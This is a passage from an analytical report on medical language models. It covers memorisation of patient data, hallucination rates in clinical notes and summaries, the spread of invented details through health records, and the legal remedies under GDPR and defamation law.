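| After fine-tuning | 2.29% | 28.17% |

When prompted with 50 tokens, the original model never reproduced a passage of that length, so chance can't easily explain the fine-tuned model's 2.29%. When prompted with 500 tokens, the original model matched 7.24% of the records without having seen them, perhaps because clinical notes repeat stock phrases. About a quarter of the fine-tuned model's matches with 500-token prompts might therefore not be memorisation.

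Stopping training earlier would not have solved the problem. In the other model tested, memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

The fine-tuned Llama model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected information: 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. A program flagged possible identifiers in the 10,000 outputs, and the researchers checked each one against the patient's notes. They also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the source text, and found 30 identifiers that the program had missed and 98 other sensitive details, such as a history of substance use.

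This procedure was designed to find leaks, so it did not count identifiers that matched nothing in the notes. Some of those would have been invented, such as a false date or the name of a doctor who doesn't exist. Li and colleagues don't appear to report how many there were. Their figures therefore show that a medical model can leak, but not whether it leaks more often than it invents.

### Names from Munich that a model had never seen

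Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, studied personal details that a model reads during training but never has to write. Their main medical dataset was 26,306 German discharge summaries from an orthopaedic department in Munich. They trained models to write follow-up plans from the summaries, after masking names and other identifiers in the plans.

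In the test, a model received the 50 tokens that came before a person's name in a summary and continued the text. One measure counted every name in the output that matched anyone in the dataset. The table shows the results for Llama 3.2 1B, with the number of different names in brackets.

| Prompt | Matches before fine-tuning | Matches after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 tokens alone | 1,940 (719) | 1,604 (1,334) |
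| The 50 tokens and the first letter of the name | 9,638 (3,974) | 11,754 (4,453) |
| The 50 tokens with a request to "recover" the text | 45,637 (17,282) | 46,186 (17,725) |

The recovery prompt produces 17,725 matching names from the fine-tuned model and 17,282 from the original model, which can't have memorised private files it never saw. The original model may have guessed common German names or copied names from the prompt. Its results suggest that most of the fine-tuned model's matches also have a cause other than memorisation, although Szep and colleagues take the high counts as a sign that the simpler prompt underestimates memorisation.

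The rise from 719 to 1,334 different names is also unreliable, although it looks more like memorisation. Over five training runs, the number ranged from 343 to 2,014. A stricter measure counted only the exact name that came next in the summary. When given the first letter, the original model got 15 different names right, and the fine-tuned models averaged 14.

Fine-tuning did make the model assign higher probabilities to the real names. The model may have memorised them, or it may have learned where names occur in a discharge summary and which ones are common in Munich. Comparing these probabilities with those for names left out of the training data would help to distinguish the two explanations. Other models gave different results. In Qwen3-1.7B, the number of different matching names rose from 1,528 to 4,626, which is harder to explain as guessing.

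The Yale and Munich results are compatible because a surname can easily match the training data by chance, while thirty consecutive tokens are very unlikely to. So an outsider who gets a real patient's name from a model has learned very little about whether the name came from that data, even if the hospital confirms that the patient exists.

### Do privacy protections change the rate of invention?

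Szep and colleagues also tested methods intended to reduce memorisation. One was differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can change the weights and adds random noise to the changes. On the discharge summaries, it reduced the average number of matching names from 1,562 to 327 with the simplest prompt. But it protects individual records, so a detail that recurs in several letters about one patient gets weaker protection.

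The result was different on 2,553 pathology reports from the same hospital, where matching identifiers of all kinds rose from 130 with ordinary fine-tuning to 269 with differential privacy. The researchers suspect that the noise made the model less coherent and led it to produce memorised or hallucinated details. A simpler possible explanation is that the noise may have kept fine-tuning from changing the model much, since the original model already had 265 matches. The model trained with differential privacy also scored only 55% on the medical task, compared with 86% after ordinary fine-tuning, which supports this explanation.

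When the prompt included the first letter of the name, one run on the discharge summaries with a stricter privacy setting produced 17,405 matches, compared with 5,624 for the looser setting and 11,754 without protection. Stricter privacy should make the model remember less, so many of the extra matches were probably guesses. However, results varied a lot between runs.

Another method, direct preference optimisation, trained the models to prefer text with masked names to the same text with the names left in. With the simplest prompt, it cut matches from 5,469 to 18 in a model with 8 billion weights. It would presumably reduce invented names as well, since the model learns to write a placeholder instead, but there is no obvious reason it would stop the model from inventing a diagnosis.

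Unlearning methods lower the probability of particular names after training. Because a model's probabilities must add up to 1, the probability removed from the true name moves to other tokens, and some of it could move to a false name. The model might then invent a name where it would previously have leaked the real one.

Neither the Yale nor the Munich study measured how often a model invented details about people outside its training data, so neither shows whether privacy protections change that rate. The experiments on artificial biographies suggest the rate could rise or fall. A model that has stored less about its patients has to guess about them more often. But Zucchet and colleagues' models became overconfident about people not in their training data only as they began to recall individuals, so a model that stores less might invent details with less confidence. To find out, a hospital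 would have to keep some patients out of training and count the false details the model gives about them, with and without the protection.

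## How often do medical models invent patient details?

No study appears to have measured how often a fine-tuned medical model invents details about a named patient when it has no record to read. Researchers have measured how often models add unsupported details while working from a record, or make errors about medicine in general. Their results range from about 1% of sentences to more than 70% of answers. Much of that range exists because they counted different things, so none of these figures gives the error rate for questions like the one about Maria Keller.

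### Notes and summaries

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported the lowest rate, 1.47%, in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4, which they did not fine-tune, write clinical notes from transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. Of 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, 191 contained something the transcript didn't support. The reviewers judged that 84 of those could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them.

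Clinicians sign whole notes, though, and these averaged 29 sentences. If the errors fell at random across sentences, about 35% of notes would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster.

The 1.47% also combines 18 experiments, most of which tried different prompts or ways of organising the work, so it isn't the rate of any single system. In one experiment, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the total. The two best set-ups produced one and two major hallucinations, each in 25 notes. Another of the 18 sets appears to consist of notes that clinicians wrote, which had slightly more hallucinations than the model's notes but fewer omissions. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from its product.

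*CuraView* (2026) reports a much higher rate for Meditron-7B, a model with extra pretraining on medical text. Meditron wrote discharge summaries for 25 patients in MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. An automated detector flagged 45 of the 154 sentences (29%), 38 of them as invented facts. No physician checked the flags, so some may be false alarms.

Meditron's rate per sentence is 20 times GPT-4's. But its summaries averaged only six sentences, so it had about four times as many flagged sentences per document (1.8 against 0.4).

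Measured hallucination rates also depend on how strictly raters judge the text. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) cites rates of 15% to 35% for clinical notes but argues that the usual tests don't allow for legitimate clinical inference. Suppose a transcript mentions that a patient takes metformin, and the note lists type 2 diabetes. A strict rater would mark the diagnosis as unsupported, while another might accept it as what any clinician would conclude. The strict rating is defensible because doctors also prescribe metformin for other conditions.

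### Removing names from records

Models can invent patient details even when their only task is to remove identifying details from a record. In *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification*, Kuo, Soltan and colleagues (2025) used five general language models and four specialised tools to remove names, dates and other identifiers from 3,650 radiology and pathology records at a UK hospital group.

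Gemma-7B, one of the smaller models, added text throughout. It invented a recent injury, gave treatment advice and translated records into other languages. Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini added explanations of the task and long strings of punctuation, but the researchers saw neither once the prompt contained ten worked examples. They saw no hallucinations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or the specialised tools.

These findings come from reading the output, and the study gives no hallucination rate. It reports how closely each output's wording matched the original record, on a scale where 1 is identical. Records redacted by clinicians scored 0.93, while Gemma's output never scored above 0.07. A low score can also mean that a model deleted too much, as Llama and Phi often did, so the score doesn't measure hallucination alone.

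The specialised tools probably did better because such tools generally label the words to remove, whereas a chat model writes the whole record out again and can change any part of it. The researchers fine-tuned one of the specialised tools, AnonCAT, on 365 of the hospital group's records. It still invented nothing, but the share of names it caught fell from 98% to 79%, possibly because it had lost some of what it had learned in earlier training.

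Invented details are hard to catch in redacted medical records because the researchers who receive the records usually can't see the originals. Digital Health's *LLMs hallucinate when removing patient info from EPR, finds study* (2025) quotes the study team's warning that fabricated clinical information poses "a non-trivial risk to the integrity of downstream research". *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a survey of language models used to redact records, found only one earlier study that measured how well clinical content survived redaction.

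### Answering questions about a record

*Med-HEAL* (Liao, Franco and colleagues, 2026) tested BioMistral-7B, a model fine-tuned on medical research papers. They gave it discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and 962 questions about them. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and marked 348 (36%) as wrong. Accuracy was 74% when the prompt contained one summary and 39% when it contained three.

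It is unclear how many of the 348 errors were inventions. GPT-4o labelled 341 as factual errors and 286 as incomplete reasoning, with many answers in both groups, but only 18 as "fabricated sources". It seems to have missed many inventions. In one case, the reference answer attributed a patient's fracture to a drug and described a hip replacement. BioMistral instead described a different operation and a fall while squatting. The human reviewers called this a fabrication, but GPT-4o's explanation discussed the drug's correct name and the usual surgery for such fractures.

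Three medical students checked a sample of 100 of GPT-4o's verdicts. GPT-4o accepted 95.4% of the answers that the students considered right and 15.4% of those they considered wrong. Liao and colleagues used these figures to correct the measured accuracy:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − 0.154) / (0.954 − 0.154)

For BioMistral's 63.8%, this gives about 60%. But BioMistral's reported corrected accuracy in a later comparison of five models is only 48%, so something else about the run or the marking must have differed.

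General models of similar size did far better in that comparison, with Llama-3.1-8B reaching 92% and Qwen3-8B reaching 96%. The gap is poor evidence that medical fine-tuning causes errors, because BioMistral builds on an older model that can take in only about 4,000 tokens, and long discharge summaries can use up most of that. A fairer test would compare BioMistral with the model it came from.

### General medical questions

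Kim and colleagues had models put events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses from case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and physicians marked the errors in their answers. One answer wrongly reported an irregular pulse among a patient's emergency department findings. According to *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o had the highest hallucination rate of the models Kim and colleagues compared. On a separate benchmark, they found that older models, including ones built for medicine, often hallucinated more than newer general models.

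The red-teaming study in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* points slightly the other way. It tested 15 models, including two tuned for medicine (MedGemma and HuatuoGPT-o1), on 131 difficult medical prompts. The medical models hallucinated on 64% of the prompts on average and the general ones on 67%, a difference of about four prompts. The comparison between MedGemma and Gemma-3, the general model it is based on, is more informative. MedGemma hallucinated less in every category.

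Both percentages come from prompts chosen because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had always hallucinated on them, so neither describes ordinary use. The definition of hallucination is also broad, so invented details make up only part of the count.

The published headline rate is 74%, but the group averages work out to about 67% across all 15 models. Errors by the automated detector may explain the difference. Its published scores suggest it catches about 83% of hallucinations and wrongly flags about 20% of sound answers. Correcting 67% for those errors, with the same kind of formula that Liao and colleagues used, gives roughly 74%.

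#### Results from 2026 on newer models

Newer models still invent medical codes when they can't look them up. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 and two Claude models on SNOMED, a standard vocabulary that gives each medical concept a numeric code. Without retrieval, between 11% and 19% of the codes they produced did not exist. With retrieval, the two Claude models invented one code each.

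The measured rate of invention depends on whether repeats are counted. In one test, 19% of all the codes Claude Sonnet produced were invented, but the share was 52.5% when each distinct code was counted only once. Presumably the common codes, which it repeated often, were real, and many of the rare ones were invented. Patients' details are more like the rare codes, since most appear in very few documents, but this comparison is an inference.

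Reported rates for chest X-rays are much higher, but they don't only measure invented patient histories. *HalluCXR* (2026) used keyword matching to look for hallucinations in models' descriptions of the images, and found them in 71% of outputs from both GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash. BiomedCLIP also had a rate of 62%, even though it doesn't generate text, so the measure must include many misread images.

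### When doctors' summaries teach a model to add details

Fine-tuning can also teach a model to add unsupported details if the training examples contain them. A doctor who writes a summary for a patient may know things that the notes leave out, perhaps from a bedside conversation or a change of plan just before discharge. If a hospital fine-tunes a model to turn notes into such summaries, training rewards the model for stating details that aren't in the notes. The model can't infer the true details for a new patient, so it learns to supply likely ones. This happens even when the patient's record is in the prompt.

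In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), two senior medical students compared 100 doctor-written summaries from MIMIC-IV with the part of the notes that describes the hospital stay. They found 286 details that this part did not support, including a few that it contradicted. Most were probably not mistakes, because the doctors could also draw on the rest of the record and their own knowledge.

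The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on the 100 original summaries, and separately on a cleaned set from which they had removed or replaced those details. Each version wrote summaries for the same 20 hospital stays.

| Average per summary | Trained on original summaries | Trained on cleaned summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 2.60 | 1.55 |
| Key facts missing | 3.77 | 3.73 |
| Length in words | 98 | 96 |

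The first version's rate was close to the doctors' average of 2.86. One of its summaries included an instruction for a patient to increase metformin to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that the notes did not mention. Cleaning mainly removed such additions. Unsupported medical conditions fell from 16 to 7 across the 20 summaries, while contradictions rose from 3 to 4.

This was a small test, and the counts varied so much between summaries that chance could account for part of the drop. The students also often disagreed at first, and only 59% of the hallucinations in the generated summaries were marked by both. Nobody tested Llama before fine-tuning, so the study can't show whether training on the original summaries made it worse. Results from GPT-4 suggest that it may have. GPT-4 made 9 errors in 20 summaries with no examples, 14 with five original summaries in the prompt, and 8 with five cleaned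 ones.

This can go unnoticed if a hospital chooses a model by how closely its summaries match doctors' wording. Hegselmann and colleagues trained a smaller model, LED, on tens of thousands of the doctors' summaries, and it got the best scores on most measures of that similarity. But the students gave LED's summaries a median rating of 3 out of 5 for agreement with the notes, the same as the doctors' summaries, and they rated GPT-4's higher.

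The same cause may partly explain the invented appointment dates in the Erlangen letters, if the physicians' original letters included dates that were missing from the model's input. Researchers have since continued to look for training methods that reduce such additions. For example, *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026) uses a hallucination detector to guide training.

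### Why the rates can't be averaged

An average of these results would combine sentences, answers, codes and whole summaries, with judges ranging from doctors to other language models.

| Study | Model and any medical training | What counts as an error | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | GPT-4, none | Sentence the transcript doesn't support | Doctors | 1.47% of sentences |
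| *CuraView* | Meditron-7B, medical text | Sentence with a suspected hallucination | Automated detector | 29% of sentences |
| Liao and colleagues | BioMistral-7B, research papers | Answer that doesn't match the reference | GPT-4o | 36% of answers |
| *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* | 15 models, two with medical tuning | Any of seven kinds of fault | Automated detector | 63% (proprietary) and 72.5% (open) of answers |
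| *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* | GPT-5.2 and Claude, none | Code that doesn't exist | Check against real codes | 11–19% of codes |
| Hegselmann and colleagues | Llama 2 70B, 100 patient summaries | Detail that the notes don't support or that is wrong | Medical students | 1.55–2.60 per summary |

Only the last row gives a rate for a model fine-tuned on patient records. Meditron, BioMistral and the two medical models in the red-teaming study learned from broader medical material rather than one hospital's files.

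None of the studies in the table tested how well models recall facts about individuals without a source document. The SNOMED test without retrieval required models to recall codes from their weights, but those codes are public. The studies of notes, summaries and discharge questions all gave the model a transcript or record.

The rates are also not a rough guide to hallucination on closed-book questions about strangers. Any diagnosis a model gives for Keller without a record is unsupported, so its hallucination rate on such questions is the share it answers instead of abstaining. A model that makes very few errors when summarising records could still answer all of these questions.

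### Synthetic patients who match nobody

In research on synthetic health data, almost every record is invented, and this usually does little harm. Hospitals that can't share real patient data sometimes share synthetic tables instead, in which each row describes an artificial patient. In *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data*, Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) generated such tables from 12 large health datasets. They trained seven kinds of generator, none of them a language model, each on 10,000 real records at a time.

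They counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if no one in the full dataset had the same combination of values. The median rate was 99.1%, largely because so many combinations are possible. A table with 20 columns and five possible values in each has about 95 trillion, so even a dataset of a million people contains only a tiny fraction of them. Even a plausible new patient will usually match no one in the dataset. The rate rose as the tables became more complex.

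Pilgram and colleagues then used the synthetic tables to train models that predict patients' outcomes, and tested those models on real patients. In most cases, the hallucination rate had no detectable effect on the models' AUROC scores. In the worst case, raising the share of hallucinated records from 0% to 100% would lower the score by about 0.02. They could estimate this effect from only a fifth of the trained generators, because the rates varied too little in the other datasets.

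The synthetic tables were not always good substitutes for real data. For California hospital discharges, one type of prediction model scored 0.81 when trained on real records but typically only 0.67 when trained on synthetic ones. The share of records that matched nobody doesn't seem to explain such losses. A prediction model depends on overall relationships, such as those between age, diagnosis and survival, and a table can preserve these even if every row is artificial. Some distance from the real patients is also desirable for privacy.

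Invented details can also be useful in artificial clinical notes used to test software. *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models* suggests that these details may imitate the noise in real notes.

Some researchers have proposed using synthetic patients as the comparison group in a clinical trial, matched to the people who receive the treatment. Pilgram and colleagues suspect that hallucinated records could do more damage there, although nobody has tested this systematically. Doctors could also stop trusting a dataset that contains impossible records, such as a woman with prostate cancer. A synthetic row becomes a false medical record once someone attaches it to a real person's name, and a model does this when it gives Maria Keller a diagnosis.

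## What harm follows when an invented detail is acted on?

An invented detail does harm when someone relies on it, and several people may have passed it on by then. Suppose a patient goes into hospital with an infection, and a model drafts an admission note that lists a penicillin allergy nobody mentioned. A hurried doctor signs the note, and another doctor copies the allergy into a discharge letter. Two years later, a surgeon avoids the antibiotic that would have worked best. The hospital also fine-tunes its next model on the signed note.

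Researchers have mostly studied these steps one at a time. Clinicians remove many errors during review, but people are worse at rejecting wrong output when it is plausible or hard to check. Later readers are less likely than the first to notice an error.

### The draft and its first reader

AI scribes, which turn a recorded consultation into a note, can insert plausible diagnoses or symptoms that nobody discussed, according to *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*. Some additions are easy to notice. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft from a heart clinic that included "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had talked about having had cancer. The advice stood out because cardiologists don't usually give it, but an invented penicillin allergy would not stand out in the allergy section of a note.

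Checking a draft clearly helps. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made by speech recognition. But many speech-recognition errors look wrong, as when the software in the heart clinic turned the drug nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". A language model's inventions tend to read like ordinary medical text, so reviewers may well catch a smaller share of them.

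*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Six physicians each wrote a final note from that draft. Five removed the false procedures, but the least experienced physician left them in. If those rates held generally, about one signed note in 300 would contain an invented procedure, but this estimate is very weak because it rests on a single error.

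*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians edit most AI-drafted notes before signing them, but an edited note may still contain invented details. Many of the edits restore missing details or adapt the text to a specialty's habits, much of which a doctor can do without checking whether every statement is true.

Even noticing an error may not be enough to prevent harm. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his mid-twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening in London. He had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Annie, a tool made by Anima Health, wrote a summary that left out the tonsillitis and listed chest pain, "likely angina due to coronary artery disease" and type 2 diabetes, with drugs and doses. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road in "Health City".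 The address looks like placeholder text, so the whole entry may have come from a template or a worked example, but nobody has confirmed this.

According to an NHS representative, the member of staff reviewing the summary spotted the mistake and began correcting it, but was distracted and saved the original version. A nurse finally questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test. The representative called the incident a one-off human error. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such errors are "fairly inevitable" when the summaries are completely inaccurate. This seems the better explanation, because a safeguard that depends on one person saving the right file will sometimes fail.

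### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases.

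The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%; the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. These averages include the three cases on which both groups had correct advice. If the planted errors caused the whole difference, scores on the affected cases fell by roughly 28 points.

The trial had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better without it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an earlier simulation with 223 health professionals that included that comparison. The professionals were significantly less accurate with wrong advice than with no advice.

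Experience gives some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
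|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working product, and real tools may be wrong less often. A lower error rate might not protect people from the remaining errors, because users have little reason to keep checking a tool that is nearly always right.

Warnings can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw advice from ChatGPT-5.1, with errors planted in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each case from three other language models. Those physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

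These experiments tested diagnosis. Checking a draft note for invented history is a different task and could be harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to a machine when its output is difficult to verify. A doctor can reason about whether a diagnosis fits the symptoms, but has to search Keller's files or ask her to find out whether she is allergic to penicillin.

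### The signed record and its later readers

Once a doctor signs a note, its statements look the same whether a person or a model wrote them. Other clinicians then copy them into later notes. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, examined 173 progress notes that trainee doctors wrote in an American intensive care unit in 2022. Every note contained copied text, and 46% contained text from another author. In 86% of the notes, the copied text had at least one error.

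Of the 521 errors, 61% were omissions, such as a drug the patient was receiving that the plan didn't mention. The other 201 were wrong or outdated statements, a little over one per note. One reviewer did all the checking. The unit was not using AI to write its notes, so the results don't measure how often models invent details, but they do suggest that an invented detail could easily pass from one note to the next.

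Models now read records too, and they also pass errors on. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, planted unsupported diagnoses in the notes of 300 real hospital admissions. One model reworded a passage in a patient's notes to make a control version, then added a diagnosis to the same passage as an unresolved possibility. A second model summarised the hospital stay from each version. The researchers counted a diagnosis as passed on only if it appeared in the summary of the altered notes and not in the control summary.

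The main reader repeated 24.6% of the planted diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do. For five other readers, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the common diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the rare ones. When the readers repeated a diagnosis, they almost always kept it as a possibility and hardly ever presented it as confirmed. Standard measures of summary quality barely changed, so a hospital relying on them would not have noticed the planted diagnoses.

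Liu and colleagues planted diagnoses in clinical notes that predate language models. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the planted diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 had reached the summary, and five of the seven seemed likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. An invented allergy might spread further than these diagnoses did, because notes usually state an allergy as a fact, not a possibility.

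The patient is often the last check on an error in the record. In *Patient and caregiver perceptions of electronic health records interoperability in the NHS*, patients described wrong information being passed from one service to another, and some were uncomfortable about being the final judge of their own records. Patients can deny a diagnosis they never had only if they are conscious, are asked and know what the record contains. The man in London found out what his record contained only because a letter arrived.

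### Models trained on the record

If the hospital fine-tunes its next model on Keller's file, the false allergy becomes training data, and the new model could reproduce it accurately. Under a strict definition, this would no longer be a hallucination because the record supports it, and a search of the hospital's files would return a match.

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, studied what happens to a model's output when AI-written records replace real ones. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older model, on 216,307 radiology reports, had it write new ones, fine-tuned a fresh copy on those alone, and repeated the process. By the fourth generation trained on synthetic text, the reports used about 200 different words, down from 12,078, and masses, nodules and fractures had disappeared from the sample.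 Across the study, the rate of false reassurance, where a model issued a reassuring report but missed a life-threatening condition, tripled to 40%.

Repeated training on a model's output removed rare findings and kept common ones. By inference, it would tend to remove a single invented allergy, along with real allergies that few patients have, but reinforce an invented case of diabetes. This indicates only the direction of the change, because no hospital would train solely on a model's output, and mixing in real data while filtering for quality largely preserved the variety.

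### Transcripts, case notes and accusations

Whisper, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, can write fluent sentences during silence, so a transcript may contain invented text before a language model summarises it. In a 2024 study, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings used to study a language disorder. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) recounts that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, and that 38% of those inventions (roughly 50 clips) were harmful, for example because they added violence or false associations. Recordings with long pauses had more invented text, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), which is worrying for patients who speak slowly or with difficulty.

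An Associated Press investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), reported that Whisper had invented a drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics" in one transcript, which Fortune (2024) also described. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper for decisions in which accuracy matters, but more than 30,000 clinicians were using a medical tool built on it. The tool's maker, Nabla, had fine-tuned it on medical language. The tool also deleted the original audio, so nobody could later check a transcript against what the patient said. The investigation did not show that any patient was physically harmed.

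Patients have since complained about mistakes in their records, and Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) explains that these complaints prompted its research. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a mistake from the watchdog's warning in August 2026. A scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant no sign of a kind of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, and the patient was told of a disease the test had not found. In an Australian ABC News report reposted by the forum user sem, Rebecca Green said she was in tears after a scribe's note of her urology appointment stated that she took psychedelic mushrooms.

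Social workers use similar tools, and their notes can influence whether a child stays with a family. CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by a British Christian charity, reports that 85 local authorities use them and that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records. The page draws on a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which interviewed 39 social workers from 17 authorities (Browne Jacobson, *AI transcription in social work records*, 2026). Interviews can establish that such errors happen but not how often. The institute's own account of the work, Parker's *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026), describes the time saved as potentially transformative and says the danger lies in outputs that nobody reviews properly.

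Police forces in the United States have begun to use AI to draft reports from body-camera recordings. During a trial in Heber City, Utah, one draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, apparently because a Disney film was playing in the background. Nobody would act on that error, but an invented threat or admission would be much harder to spot.

The best-known accusation against a private person came from ChatGPT, a general chatbot. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked whether it had any information about him. It falsely replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The privacy organisation noyb took up his case, and its *AI hallucinations* (2025) points out that the story had the right home town and the right number and gender of children. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar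 Holmen*, it is unclear where those details came from. The model may therefore have been exposed to some information about Holmen.

A German-speaking journalist had reported on trials for years when a chatbot presented him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. His name appeared alongside the crimes in the training data or on web pages the chatbot had retrieved, and the chatbot misstated his connection to them.

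| Case | Fine-tuned on private records? | Unseen person? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| London diabetes diagnosis | Not reported | Probably | Shown: false record, brief worry, needless invitation |
| "Null demyelination" | Not reported | Probably | Shown: patient told of a false diagnosis |
| Rebecca Green | Not reported | Probably | Shown: distress. Possible: biased treatment |
| Social work notes | Not reported | Probably | Shown: false records. Possible: wrong decisions about care |
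| Holmen | No sign of it; a general chatbot | Unclear | Shown: distress. Possible: damage to reputation |
| Court reporter | No sign of it; a general chatbot | No | Possible: damage to reputation |

These cases are better evidence of what happens after a model invents a detail than of why it invents one. None is a clear example of the failure in the biography experiments, because the scribes worked from a recording or document and the chatbots had learned from public text.

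#### Files outside medicine

The biography experiments are relevant to other kinds of files because two of the six attributes that the models invented were a person's employer and university. A model fine-tuned on job applications could invent a degree or a dismissal for a new candidate. Models fine-tuned on the files of a bank, an insurer or a law firm could likewise invent a missed payment, an earlier claim or a client's admission. These are inferences from the experiments, not documented cases. Lawyers have submitted court papers with citations that chatbots invented, but those citations seldom concern a private person's record.

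Errors of this kind may be less visible than medical ones. A patient can ask about an odd letter, but a rejected applicant often gets no reason for the decision and so has nothing to dispute.

### Correcting a fact that no database holds

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand the correction of errors about them. Britain has kept very similar rules. These rules work fairly well for a false entry in a patient's file. The man in London obtained his full records and found the entry that had introduced the false diabetes diagnosis. A hospital that corrects such an entry must normally also tell the organisations it sent the data to, but it may struggle to find every note that repeats or rewords the error.

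A model's weights contain no separate entry for a fact that can be looked up and corrected. In April 2024, noyb complained to a regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block it from appearing in responses to certain prompts. noyb argues that blocking hides the false information without removing it, and that a notice saying the chatbot can make mistakes does not exempt OpenAI from the duty of accuracy.

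When a model invents a detail about someone who was not in its training data, there may be nothing to remove. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai, and deleting any one of them would not have stopped it from giving a fourth. Training the model on the right date could fix that answer, but the experiments on interference suggest it might also change answers about people with similar names. Blocking a name is more reliable, but it also blocks true statements about that person and statements about everyone else with the same name.

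Regulators have not settled whether a language model's weights count as personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that a language model does not store personal data, though its outputs can contain it. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, concluded later that year that the answer depends on the model. If Hamburg is right, a person can object to what the system writes but can't demand changes to the model.

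Holmen's case might test this. On 20 March 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian Data Protection Authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output, adjust the model and pay a fine. By then, ChatGPT was searching the web when asked about a person and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false data might still be in the model. It is unclear whether the authority has since ruled.

### Defamation and negligence

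Defamation law protects people against false statements that damage their reputation, but it generally requires that someone else received the statement. This is an obstacle for Holmen because he asked ChatGPT the question himself. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* also quotes his fear that another reader could believe the answer.

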